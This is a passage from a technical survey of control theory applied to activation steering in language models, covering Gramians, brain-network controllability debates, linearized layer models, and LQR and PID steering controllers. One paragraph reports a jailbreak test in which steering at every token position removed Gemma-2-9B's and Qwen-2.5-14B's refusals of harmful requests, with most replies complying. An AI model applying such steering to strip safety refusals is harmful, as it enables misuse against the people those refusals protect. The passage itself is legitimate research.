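The simulations fail because computing the input requires inverting $W$, which magnifies rounding errors by roughly the condition number. Double precision has relative errors of about $10^{-16}$, so a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ allows a condition number of up to about $10^{10}$, near where the simulations began to fail. More digits help only a little, because the condition number grows exponentially as the operator uses fewer inputs. Some newer methods avoid the inversion. Haber, Molnar and Motter (2025), in *Global network control from local information*, approximate the inverse with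 a sparse matrix. This works even for badly conditioned Gramians, but they too found that accuracy improves as the condition number falls.

Sun and Motter also give a chain whose rank-test matrix $R$ is perfectly conditioned, but whose Gramian $W$ has a condition number that grows exponentially with the chain's length. This can't happen in a stack of layers, because the chain evolves in continuous time and layers are discrete steps. For discrete steps, $W = RR^\top$, so the condition number of $W$ is exactly the square of that of $R$.

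Sun and Motter also found that when the operator drives few nodes, the state may have to travel a long way to reach a target close to where it began. With 15% of the nodes driven and a target 0.01 away, the average path length was about 100,000. They conclude that a plan based on a linear approximation can fail on a nonlinear system, because the path leaves the region where the approximation holds.

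A steered network is partly protected from this because its state, the deviation from an unsteered run, starts at zero. Sun and Motter show that paths starting from zero shrink in proportion to the distance to the target. But the constant of proportionality can be large. In the two-step example with a coupling of 0.05, the first coordinate goes out to 20 and back to move the second by 1. A detour of that size could easily take a transformer's activations outside the range in which the Jacobians describe its layers. Motter (2015) adds in *Networkcontrology* that it seldom makes sense to ask whether a real network can reach arbitrary states, since most of them lie outside the regime in which the network works.

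### What the operator may add, and where

If the operator may add any vector at every layer, then $B(k) = I$ for all $k$. The last layer's term in the Gramian is the identity, and the other terms can only add to it:

$$W = I + \sum_{k=0}^{L-2}\Phi(L,k+1)\,\Phi(L,k+1)^\top.$$

Every eigenvalue of $W$ is therefore at least 1, so for any choice of layers, a unit change in the final state requires control energy of at most 1. Every network here passes the rank test, so the test cannot guide the design. The condition number is no better a guide, because a network whose layer outputs did not depend on their inputs would have $A(k) = 0$ and $W = I$, which gives the best possible condition number.

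Enyioha, Rahimian and colleagues (2014), in *Controllability and Fraction of Leaders in Infinite Networks*, analysed networks with a fixed, stable $A$ and a separate input to every node ($B = I$). They proved that the condition number of the controllability Gramian stays bounded as a network grows if no node's total link weight grows with it. The condition number grew without limit in fully connected networks and in star-shaped ones, where one hub connects to all the other nodes. The smallest eigenvalue was at least 1 throughout, so this growth came entirely from directions that became easier to move. They acknowledge that the bounded result is largely an artifact of setting $B = I$.

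Now suppose the operator may add any vector, but only at layer 0. One term of the Gramian is left,

$$W = \Phi\Phi^\top,$$

where $\Phi = \Phi(L,1)$ is the product of the Jacobians of all the later layers. The eigenvalues of $W$ are the squares of the factors by which $\Phi$ stretches different directions, so the condition number of $W$ is the square of the condition number of $\Phi$. Here the layers matter a great deal. If 30 layers each stretch one fixed direction 1.2 times as much as another, the ratio after all of them is $1.2^{30}$, or about 237, and the condition number of $W$ is about 56,000. With a ratio of 1.05 per layer it would be only 19. The calculation assumes that every layer favours the same direction; if the favoured directions vary, the stretches partly cancel.

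The table gives results for this 30-layer stack when the operator may add any vector, but only at certain points. In the two middle columns, the hard direction keeps its size and the easy one grows by a factor of 1.2 at each layer. In the last two columns, the easy direction keeps its size and the hard one shrinks by the same factor.

| Where the operator may push | Condition number (easy grows) | Energy for hardest unit move (easy grows) | Condition number (hard shrinks) | Energy for hardest unit move (hard shrinks) |
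|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 56,000 | 1 | 56,000 | 56,000 |
| Halfway through | 237 | 1 | 237 | 237 |
| After the last layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At all 31 of these points | 5,900 | 0.03 | 9.5 | 0.31 |

A network with a condition number of 56,000 can therefore have a worst-case energy of 1 or 56,000, so a designer needs to know both the condition number and the worst-case energy. Pushing after the last layer gives a perfect condition number because the network does not affect the result. But this is of little use for steering, because the operator must already know what the final activation should be. If the operator pushes at an earlier layer, the remaining layers compute the effect on the final activation.

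The condition numbers in the table are far below the $10^{10}$ at which Sun and Motter's calculations broke down. To reach that value, each layer would have to favour one direction by a factor of about 1.47. Errors in the steering vector are likely to cause trouble at much lower condition numbers. If an operator pushes along the hard direction before the first layer and 0.4% of the push leaks into the easy direction, then after 30 layers the leak has moved the final state about as far as the intended push. A difference-of-means vector is estimated from a sample of prompts and is unlikely to be that accurate.

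Three restrictions make controllability a useful question for a network designer. One is that the operator steers at only a few layers, and not right at the end. The result then depends on how the rest of the network transmits a push, which architecture and training can change.

The directions an operator can steer in are also limited, usually to a handful of concept vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions. Ten vectors at each of three layers can set at most 30 readouts independently, so the matrix to examine is $CWC^\top$ for those readouts.

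The third is on size. Without a limit, even a direction that the layers shrink by a factor of a million counts as reachable. With one vector per layer and a cap of $r$ on each push, the largest possible change in a concept score is, in the linear model,

$$r\,(|g_0| + |g_1| + \dots + |g_{L-1}|),$$

where the $g_k$ are the layer gains. A limit $E$ on total energy instead gives $\sqrt{E\,(g_0^2 + \dots + g_{L-1}^2)}$. For the earlier example with gains of 1, 2 and 2, a cap of 0.5 per layer allows a change of 2.5, and an energy limit of 1 allows a change of 3. The cap should be relative to the usual size of each network's activations. A cap on size makes the question meaningful even if the operator may add any vector at every layer, because overwriting the last activation no longer reaches distant targets.

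### The dispute over brain controllability

Even with sensible restrictions, a Gramian measure is worth computing only if it adds information to simpler descriptions of the same network. Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether it does. In *Controllability Of Brain Networks*, Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2014) scanned eight adults three times each with diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of nerve fibres, and estimated the connections between 234 brain regions. They used the scaled connection strengths as $A$ and computed a Gramian for each region, with that region as the only input.

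The smallest eigenvalues averaged $2.5 \times 10^{-23}$, while the largest were at least 1. Gu and colleagues concluded that a single region can control the brain in theory, but that doing so is extremely hard in practice. The published version, *Controllability of structural brain networks* (2015), adds that the smallest eigenvalues were not reproducible from one scanning session to the next.

They then scored each region in three ways. Average controllability is the trace of the region's Gramian. Modal controllability, computed from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $A$, is meant to capture how well a region can push the brain towards hard-to-reach states. Boundary controllability concerns a region's ability to join or separate groups of regions. High average scores clustered in the default mode system, which is active at rest, and high modal scores clustered in systems associated with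 cognitive control. Gu and colleagues proposed that wiring gives these systems different roles in control. However, average controllability had a correlation of 0.91 with a region's degree, a measure of how connected it is, and modal controllability had a correlation of $-0.99$. Boundary controllability, with a correlation of 0.13, was the only score that clearly measured something other than degree.

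In *Warnings and caveats in brain controllability*, Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis on four other human datasets. The smallest eigenvalues were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they argued that these values could not show that a network was controllable from one region. When they capped the energy at $10^{10}$, they needed to drive between 30% and 47% of the regions in the datasets for which they could do the calculation. In the larger of these datasets, choosing central, peripheral or random regions made little difference.

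They also rewired the brain networks at random and found the same relation between controllability and connection strength. There is a simple mathematical reason, which Gu and colleagues had noted themselves. When the entries of $A$ are small, the average controllability of region $j$ is approximately

$$1 + \sum_i a_{ij}^2.$$

The 1 is the immediate effect of a push on the region that receives it, and the rest is the sum of the region's squared connection weights. Any network with small weights has this property, including a random one.

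In *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett (2019) replied that a Gramian cannot have negative eigenvalues, so the negative values had to be numerical errors. They relied instead on an argument from Menara, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks*, that doesn't use the Gramian. It establishes from the pattern of connections alone that these brain networks are controllable from any single region for almost every choice of weights. Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett accepted that the energy required is enormous. They also compared brains with eight kinds of random network and reported that the brains occupy a separate area when the three measures are plotted together.

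Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Controllability*, traced the disagreement about random networks to how each group assigned the weights. Tu and colleagues had kept the brain's weights and moved the links, while Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett had drawn new weights from a fitted distribution. In simulations by Suweis and colleagues, the different types of network could be told apart with one weight distribution but not with another. They argued that only practical controllability matters to someone who wants to stimulate a brain, and that controllability measures are useful only if researchers can separate them from simpler measures such as degree.

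The reply is right in theory about control from a single region, but the result has no practical use. A Gramian with eigenvalues of $10^{-23}$ and 1 is so badly conditioned that neither group could have computed the smallest one reliably in double precision. The best evidence for Gu's side that the measures add something to connection strength comes from *Developmental increases in white matter network controllability* (Tang, Giusti and colleagues, 2017). When they shuffled the weights while preserving each region's total connection strength, average controllability fell from 22.6 to 19.5, so the arrangement of the connections matters somewhat, at least for the average over a whole brain.

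The critics have the stronger case when it comes to ranking individual regions. *Age-related differences in network controllability are mitigated by redundancy* (2024) still found a rank correlation of 0.82 between degree and average controllability. Predicting the outcomes of brain stimulation would settle the matter, but according to *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes* (2024), direct attempts to do so have so far had limited success.

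Trying to control less of the network's state seems to help. In *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks*, Ben Messaoud, Le Du and colleagues (2025) replaced the full state of 214 regions with a few broad patterns of activity and computed the Gramian for those alone, as $CWC^\top$. In scans of 6,134 people, the smallest eigenvalue of the full Gramian was numerically unreliable, but with five patterns or fewer, the smallest eigenvalue of the reduced Gramian was positive whichever region was the only input. Scores based on the reduced Gramian also identified influential regions in the visual and attention systems that connection strength alone did not reveal. However, controlling a few patterns well leaves the full state further from its target.

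A Gramian score for transformers needs the same kind of test. Its designer could compute the score for a trained network and for copies with the weights shuffled within each layer, then check whether it predicts the measured effects of steering better than the size of the weights does.

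## Whether layers behave like a linear system

A Gramian for a transformer can be at most as accurate as the linear model used to compute it. Amo Alonso and Pavone call the layers strongly nonlinear and write that their dynamics "admit none of the tools available for linear systems". Skifstad and colleagues, however, found a linear model of each layer accurate enough to build a controller on. They can both be right if layers are nearly linear close to normal activity and far from linear elsewhere. The linear model's usefulness for steering depends on how far from normal activity it remains accurate.

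### Linearization around a reference run

Linearization starts from a reference run with activations $\bar x_k$. If the activation entering layer $k$ differs from the reference by $\delta$, the layer's output is

$$f_k(\bar x_k + \delta) = f_k(\bar x_k) + A_k\,\delta + r_k(\delta), \qquad \|r_k(\delta)\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}L_k\|\delta\|^2.$$

$A_k$ is the Jacobian at the reference, and $r_k$ is the linear model's error. $L_k$ bounds how fast the Jacobian can change as the activation moves, and is zero for an exactly linear layer. The bound on the error grows with the square of the deviation from the reference, so doubling the deviation doubles the predicted effect but can quadruple the error.

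Nettasinghe and Joseph use the unsteered run on the same prompt as the reference. This is the most accurate choice near that run, but it requires new Jacobians for each prompt. Skifstad and colleagues instead average the activations over a set of prompts that show the desired behaviour, such as non-toxic text, and use one set of Jacobians for every prompt. These averages don't come from a single run, so feeding the average activation into layer $k$ doesn't give exactly the average activation at layer $k+1$. The difference, $\varepsilon_k$, is a source of error in addition to $r_k$.

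Both groups freeze every token but the last. This makes no difference within a single pass if the operator pushes only the last token, because attention in these models carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. It does matter if the operator pushes at every position.

The effect can be large. In jailbreaking tests by Skifstad and colleagues, pushing only the last token stopped Gemma-2-9B from refusing any of 104 harmful requests, but only 14% of its replies did what the request asked. Applying the same control law at every position raised that share to 77%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the share rose from 69% to 97%. The researchers suspect that the model represents "not refusing" and "complying" differently, and that pushes at all positions affect both.

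### How much Jacobians vary between prompts

An exactly linear layer has the same Jacobian at every activation, so one test of linearity is to compare a layer's Jacobians across prompts. Skifstad and colleagues did this with the singular value decomposition, $A = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are input directions, the entries of $\Sigma$ are the factors by which the layer stretches them, and the columns of $U$ are the output directions they end up in. For two Jacobians $A$ and $A'$, they kept the $m$ largest stretch factors with their output directions and computed

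$$\text{sim}_m(A, A') = \frac{\|(U\Sigma)^\top U'\Sigma'\|_*}{\|\Sigma\|_F\,\|\Sigma'\|_F}.$$

The numerator sums the singular values of the product. This measures how much the two sets of output directions overlap, giving more weight to strongly stretched directions. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The number $m$ has to be much smaller than the dimension of the activation, because two large enough sets of directions overlap for any matrices.

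One experiment computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared every pair. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was weaker in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, clouds, it was more even across layers, with values around 0.5 in the middle. Random orthogonal matrices served as a baseline for chance overlap. The pattern was similar in Qwen-2.5-3B and two Llama models. When prompts about code were mixed with Japanese or adversarial ones, Jacobians were more similar within each kind of prompt than between kinds, though some similarity between kinds remained.

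These results are weaker evidence for linearity than they look, because the score leaves out much of what steering depends on. The formula does not include $V$, so two Jacobians that respond to completely different input directions can score 1 if their outputs line up. The score also doesn't depend on scale or sign, so a Jacobian scores 1 against twice itself or its own negative. A steering vector could therefore raise a concept score on one prompt and lower it on another even when the similarity is 1. Agreement was also weakest in the middle layers, which are a common place to steer. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, chose layer 13 of 32.

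A more direct test is to add a known vector, measure the change it causes, and compare that change with the linear model's prediction. Nettasinghe and Joseph did this for a 32-dimensional linear model of GPT-2-large.

### A controller built on the linear model

Skifstad and colleagues used their Jacobians in a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method for keeping a linear system near a target without pushing too hard. It chooses the inputs that minimise

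$$J = \delta_L^\top Q_L\,\delta_L + \sum_{k}\left(\delta_k^\top Q_k\,\delta_k + u_k^\top R_k\,u_k\right),$$

where $\delta_k$ is now the deviation from the target at layer $k$. The matrices $Q_k$ set the price of missing the target, and $R_k$ sets the price of pushing. If the designer charges only for the miss at the last layer and makes that price very high, the solution approaches the minimum-energy input from the Gramian.

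Their method, Activation-LQR, has five steps.

1. Run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as non-toxic and toxic ones, and average the last token's activations at each layer. The difference between the two averages has length $\mu_k$ and direction $v_k$.
2. Set a target of $\lambda\mu_k$ for the concept score $v_k^\top x_k$ at each layer. The operator then has a single strength setting, $\lambda$, even though activations differ in size from layer to layer.
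3. Compute the Jacobian $A_k$ of each layer at the average non-toxic activation.
4. Start with $S_L = Q_L$ and work back through the layers, computing

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1}S_{k+1}A_k, \qquad S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top S_{k+1}(A_k - K_k).$$

5. During generation, measure the concept score at each layer and add

$$u_k = (\lambda\mu_k - v_k^\top x_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

The matrix $S_k$ gives the total penalty for a deviation at layer $k$, including its penalty in all later layers, so the method accounts for the downstream effects of steering. The vector $K_k v_k$ is the same for every prompt, so Activation-LQR applies one fixed steering vector per layer, with a multiplier that depends on the current score. The Jacobians determine each vector's direction and magnitude.

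To measure toxicity, they had each model continue 1,000 prompts five times each and used a classifier to count the toxic continuations. To measure truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. They also measured perplexity (how improbable the text is according to another model, where lower is better) and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table compares Activation-LQR with the unsteered model and with the best other method on each task.

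| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs, unsteered | 4.16% | 5.14% | 3.26% | 3.72% |
| Toxic outputs, best rival | 0.50% | 0.56% | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| Toxic outputs, Activation-LQR | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| Perplexity, unsteered → steered against toxicity | 8.95 → 12.26 | 6.74 → 8.35 | 8.30 → 9.01 | 8.61 → 8.83 |
| MMLU, unsteered → steered against toxicity | 54.5 → 53.6 | 66.0 → 67.1 | 79.4 → 78.5 | 82.5 → 82.8 |
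| Truthfulness score, unsteered | 48.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 55.3 |
| Truthfulness score, best rival | 63.5 | 63.0 | 71.6 | 78.5 |
| Truthfulness score, Activation-LQR | 67.8 | 63.6 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| MMLU, unsteered → steered for truthfulness | 51.9 → 48.8 | 64.7 → 65.0 | 78.8 → 71.7 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

Activation-LQR came first on both tasks in all four models. Steering against toxicity hardly changed MMLU, but steering for truthfulness lowered it by about seven points in the two larger Qwen models. The truthfulness vectors came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so part of the truthfulness gain may be specific to that dataset. In Qwen-2.5-3B, toxicity fell from 3.40% to 0.12% but perplexity rose from 9 to 22, which Skifstad and colleagues could not explain. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model they tried, toxicity fell only from 5.64% to 1.12%.

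Feedback on the concept score might account for good steering results, so those results alone don't show that the Jacobians were useful. Skifstad and colleagues compare their method with Setpoint-PID, a controller that has the same targets and feedback but uses no Jacobians. In the toxicity test, Setpoint-PID achieved most of the reduction that their method did, with 0.80% toxic outputs in Gemma-2-2B and 0.28% in Qwen-2.5-32B.

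They also compared the two controllers over a range of strengths, using only highly toxic prompts. At moderate strengths Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity more, but at $\lambda = 2$ its text became badly repetitive in most models, while Activation-LQR's mostly did not. Comparing them at equal $\lambda$ is unfair, though, because Activation-LQR penalizes large interventions and so tends to stop short of its target. At settings where the two controllers produced similarly low toxicity, Activation-LQR's text had more distinct word pairs in four of the six models, and Setpoint-PID's had more in the two Gemma models. The Jacobians therefore seem to help, mostly with strong steering, but by less than the main results suggest.

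### Why feedback tolerates a poor model

Suppose the linear model predicts that each of ten layers passes a concept score on unchanged, but each layer actually multiplies it by 1.1. The operator wants to raise the score from 0 to 1. The minimum-energy plan adds 0.1 at every layer, but if the operator follows it without measuring the score along the way, the score ends at 1.59. If the operator instead measures the score at each layer and divides the remaining gap equally among the remaining layers, it ends at 1.11. The later pushes correct for the errors of earlier layers, so only the last layer's error remains.

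Skifstad and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under the feedback $u_k = -K_k\delta_k$, where $\delta_k$ is the deviation from the reference run, each layer acts on the deviation through $\hat A_k = A_k - K_k$ instead of $A_k$. Writing $\hat\Phi_{k,i}$ for the product $\hat A_{k-1}\cdots\hat A_i$, they show that

$$\|\delta_k\| \le \|\hat\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\|\hat\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\left(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac{1}{2}L_i\|\delta_i\|^2\right).$$

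The first term is what remains of the initial deviation. Each term of the sum is an error made at layer $i$, after passing through the layers in between. If feedback halves deviations at every layer, ten layers shrink an error about a thousandfold, and new errors of size $w$ at every layer never add up to more than $2w$. If the layers don't shrink deviations, the same errors can add up to $w$ times the number of layers.

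To check the bound, they ran Gemma-2-2B on random prompts while a controller steered each run towards the activations of another run. They measured how far each layer departed from its linear model and estimated $L_i$ as the largest value of $2\|r_i\|/\|\delta_i\|^2$ they saw. With these estimates, the bound held at every layer in ten runs. This is a mild test, because the largest value in a sample will usually be large enough for similar runs. They also ran a harder test with adversarial prompts, and with Japanese prompts that the controller steered towards a run on code. The bound became much looser, but the actual error stayed stable.

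The bound also assumes feedback on the whole deviation, but Activation-LQR, the controller in the toxicity and truthfulness tests, uses only the concept score. Layer $k$ of its linear model therefore multiplies deviations by $A_k - K_k v_k v_k^\top$, and feedback has no effect on how that layer changes deviations at right angles to $v_k$. The check is good evidence that linear models of layers can support feedback, but it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of concept steering.

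### Controllers that need no Jacobians

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which is common in industry, computes the input from the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. Nguyen and colleagues define the error $r(k)$ at layer $k$ as the average activation on prompts with the desired behaviour minus the average on prompts without it. The steering vector is

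$$u(k) = K_p\,r(k) + K_i\,\big[r(0) + r(1) + \dots + r(k-1)\big] + K_d\,\big[r(k) - r(k-1)\big].$$

The version used against toxicity computes the steering vectors one layer at a time before deployment. For each new vector, it steers the earlier layers, reruns the prompts, and uses the difference that remains. The vectors therefore reflect the average effect of steering earlier layers, without requiring a Jacobian. They don't account for how steering the current layer will affect later ones.

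Jacobians enter only in the proofs, where the average error follows

$$r(k+1) = \bar A(k)\big(r(k) - u(k)\big) + w(k).$$

$\bar A(k)$ is the average Jacobian, and $w(k)$ is a disturbance that collects everything the average doesn't capture. In one dimension, with $\bar A = 1$, constant $w$ and a proportional gain of 0.5, each layer removes half the error and adds $w$, so the error settles at $2w$ instead of zero. An integral term keeps growing while the error has the same sign, until it cancels $w$. But the accumulated sum still affects the state after the error reaches zero, so the error overshoots, and the derivative term dampens this.

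Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loop with proportional and integral terms stays stable if the integral gain is small enough. For example, if layers multiply errors by at most 1.2 and the proportional term removes half the error, any integral gain below a third keeps the loop stable. In their tests, the best integral gains were much lower, around 0.05 to 0.10.

PID steering cut toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama-3-8B. With only the proportional term, the same procedure cut them to 0.68% and 1.21%. MMLU fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama. When Skifstad and colleagues ran PID steering, it worked about as well on Llama-3-8B but failed on Qwen-2.5-14B, where 3.52% of outputs were toxic, compared with 3.26% without steering.

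Another controller without Jacobians is the per-layer rule mentioned earlier, which returns a feature to an allowed band with the smallest possible push. Cheng and Amo Alonso developed it for language models. They train a linear probe, which estimates the feature from the activation as $s = p^\top x + b$. If the allowed band runs from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$, the correction, which Amo Alonso and Pavone restate, is

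$$u = \begin{cases}(s_{\max} - s)\,p/\|p\|^2 & \text{if } s > s_{\max},\\ (s_{\min} - s)\,p/\|p\|^2 & \text{if } s < s_{\min},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the reading is 0.9, the upper limit is 0.5 and $p$ has length 2, the push has length 0.2. A fixed steering vector would shift every reading by the same amount, leaving some outside the band and moving others that were already inside it. The formula works no matter how nonlinear the layers are, because only the probe has to be linear. But it guarantees only the probe's reading, and the model's behaviour depends on all the computation that follows.

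*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The probe reads the average activation over all tokens, and the controller adds the same vector to every token, which is provably the smallest change that shifts the average by a given amount. The share of simulated runs in which the robot grasped a wine bottle by its base, as intended, rose from 28% to 73%. On a real robot, the share in which it picked up a full coffee mug by the handle rose from 14% to 74%. Choosing between a banana and a metal fork for a blender, it picked the banana in 100% of 50 runs, up from 52%. The correction guarantees that every reading falls inside the band, so the roughly one quarter of grasping runs that still failed did so despite correct readings.

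| | PID steering | Band projection | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer Jacobians | Only in the proofs | None | Computed once, at average activations |
| Measured during the run | Nothing | Probe reading | Concept score |
| Push at each layer | Fixed vector | Along the probe direction, zero inside the band | Along $K_k v_k$, in proportion to the gap |
| Takes later layers into account | No | No | Yes |

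Activation-LQR also takes more compute and memory to run. It slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and its stored matrices took up about 2 gigabytes, although storing only the vectors $K_k v_k$ would be enough for a fixed concept. Buurmeijer and colleagues measured an overhead of about 1% for band projection in their robot model.

### Where the linear model breaks down

Large pushes cause trouble partly because of normalization. The attention part and the multilayer perceptron each take as input a copy of the activation that the layer has rescaled to a standard length. Suppose the activation has length 10, the standard length is 1, and the operator pushes at right angles to the activation. A linear model predicts that the push will appear in the rescaled copy at a tenth of its length.

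| Length of push | Linear prediction | Actual size in the rescaled copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0995 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.95 |

The linear prediction is nearly perfect when the push is a tenth as long as the activation, but badly wrong when it is three times as long. The residual stream still carries the whole push forward, so the only error is in predicting what the layer adds to the stream.

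Attention has a similar limit. For each token, attention computes a score for every token it can draw on, then uses an exponential function to convert the scores to weights that sum to 1. If two tokens start with equal weights of 0.5 and a push raises the first one's score by 1, its weight rises to 0.73, close to the linear prediction of 0.75. If the push raises the score by 4, the weight rises to 0.98, but the linear prediction is 1.5, which is above the maximum possible weight of 1.

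The behaviour may not respond linearly even if the concept score does. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and church at the same time, they raised $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 2.5 in equal steps, and the share of stories about football went from 14% to 61%, 81%, 88% and 90%. The share had to level off eventually because it can't exceed 100%, but a linear forecast from the first two points would already have given 108% at the third.

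A Jacobian can also mislead because it measures the slope at a single point. Where the slope is close to zero, the linear model predicts that a push will have almost no effect, but a slightly larger push might move the activation into a region where the output changes abruptly. Buurmeijer and colleagues saw hints of this when they added increasing multiples of a probe's direction at one layer. The robot's movement commands changed gradually, with larger pushes producing larger changes. The gripper command, which can only be open or closed, responded less regularly.

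Sensitivity also depends on direction. The Jacobians that Skifstad and colleagues computed had a few very large singular values and many small ones, with nearly the same profile from prompt to prompt. However, their similarity scores compare only activations that prompts produce. Strong steering can move an activation to places that no prompt reaches, and the scores provide no evidence about the Jacobians there. When the researchers increased the penalty for missing the target, toxicity fell towards zero but the text soon became incoherent, which they attribute to the sensitivity of the activations.

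Linear models are also harder to apply when generating many tokens. The model picks one token at the end of each pass, and a small change in the probabilities only occasionally changes that choice. When it does, every later pass starts from different text, and a Jacobian cannot describe this jump. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that in most of their training, models predict the next token of correct text and never have to recover from their own mistakes, so small early errors can compound. Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating token choice as a disturbance. Their controller can correct the concept score at each new token, but it doesn't measure anything else about the text. Their tests allowed at most 100 new tokens for toxicity and 50 for truthfulness, so it is unclear how well the method would work on long replies.

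### What a local Gramian cannot guarantee

A Gramian built from Jacobians describes the linear model exactly, but it describes the network only near the reference run. Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, make this point about neural ordinary differential equations, which are networks with continuous depth. Such a network may have several equilibria, which are states that do not change under a constant input. Each equilibrium has a basin, the set of starting states from which the network moves towards it. To move the state between basins, an operator may have to take it through unstable regions far from the reference run, where the Jacobians no longer apply. A Gramian of full rank therefore shows only that the linear model is controllable.

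Islam and Bhadani trained a network to imitate a simple electrical circuit and found that the Gramians had full rank along every path they tested. But the circuit is linear and has a single equilibrium, so this example could not have shown the failure they warn about.

A stack of layers ends after a few dozen steps, so equilibria matter less, but the same failure can occur in a single step. Suppose the final state is one number, and the rest of the network turns a push $u$ into $\tanh(u)$. At $u=0$ the slope is 1, so the Gramian is 1 and has full rank. The linear model predicts that moving the state to 2 takes an energy of 4, but no push can move it there because $\tanh$ never exceeds 1. The linear model can also make the opposite error. If the network turns $u$ into $u^3$, the slope at zero and the Gramian are both 0, so the linear model predicts that no push will have any effect, even though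 a push of 2 moves the state to 8.

A full-rank Gramian guarantees that the operator can reach every sufficiently small change in the final state. How small the change must be depends on how quickly the Jacobians change, which the Gramian does not measure. Two networks with the same Gramian can therefore follow their linear models over very different ranges of pushes. A designer who compares networks by their Gramians should also measure this range, for instance by increasing the size of a push until the actual change in the readout differs from the linear prediction by more than 10%.

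## Which layers respond to intervention

A designer who relies on the Gramian needs it to predict which layers respond to steering and how strong the steering must be. Nettasinghe and Joseph tested this most directly, using the GPT-2 family of language models from 2019. For every layer, they predicted the layer gain, which is the change in the final concept score per unit of steering added at that layer, and then measured it in the full network.

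### A 32-dimensional model of GPT-2

The test covered ten two-class tasks, such as telling toxic comments from harmless ones or positive reviews from negative ones. For each task, Nettasinghe and Joseph split labelled prompts into three sets: one for finding steering directions, one for fitting the linear model and one for measuring gains. They built the model in four steps.

1. At each layer $k$, take the difference of means between the two classes for the last token and scale it to length 1. This is the steering direction $v_k$. The concept score is the final activation's dot product with $v_L$.
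2. Choose 32 directions at each layer and make them the columns of a matrix $P_k$. One of them is $v_k$. To find the other 31, follow pushes from earlier layers through Jacobians averaged over 128 prompts, and keep the directions they move into.
3. For each prompt, shrink every layer's Jacobian to a 32-by-32 matrix, $\bar A_k = P_{k+1}^\top A_k P_k$, and compute $\bar B_k = P_{k+1}^\top A_k v_k$, which describes how a push at that layer enters the next.
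4. Multiply these matrices to predict the gain, $g_k = v_L^\top P_L\,\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_{k+1}\bar B_k$, and average it over prompts.

The measured gain for layer $k$ is the difference in score between a run with $0.1\,v_k$ added before the layer and a run with it subtracted, divided by 0.2. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured gains.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-large |
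|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.995 |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.997 |

In GPT-2-large, the rank correlation was 0.99 or higher on every task, even though the gain profiles had different shapes. On some tasks the gain rose almost steadily towards the last layer, and on others it plateaued across the middle and late layers.

Nettasinghe and Joseph conclude that small linear models describe larger transformers better than smaller ones. They tested three models from one family, and almost all of the improvement came between the second and the third. The correlations also mainly test the reduction to 32 dimensions. For a small enough push, the product of the full Jacobians equals the measured gain by the definition of a derivative, in a GPT-2 of any size. A prediction can then fail only if the 32 directions miss part of the push's path, or if gains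 differ between the two sets of prompts. The lower correlations in the smaller models therefore probably don't mean that their layers are less linear. A check with pushes between 0.01 and 0.5 is better evidence for linearity, because agreement stayed high over a broad range of push sizes.

### The cheapest schedule

As shown earlier, the cheapest schedule in the linear model pushes each layer in proportion to its gain. If the vector $h$ holds the gains, putting $h^\top$ in place of $R$ in the minimum-energy formula gives the inputs that change the score by $\Delta y$:

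$$u^* = \frac{h\,\Delta y}{\|h\|^2}.$$

Suppose four layers have gains of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and the operator wants to raise the score by 1. Then $\|h\|^2 = 1.54$, and the minimum energy is $\Delta y^2/\|h\|^2 = 0.65$.

| Schedule | Inputs | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to gain | 0.13, 0.32, 0.65, 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Uniform | 0.45 at each layer | 0.83 |
| Third layer only | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
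| Last layer only | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 4 |
| First layer only | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 25 |

Nettasinghe and Joseph tried the same kinds of schedule on the full GPT-2-large. They kept each schedule's proportions fixed and scaled it up until the concept score rose by a target amount between 0.05 and 0.2. The schedule from the linear model needed the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task and at every target. Uniform steering often needed two to five times as much, and last-layer steering often needed about ten times as much. Steering at a single early or random layer often needed ten to several thousand times as much.

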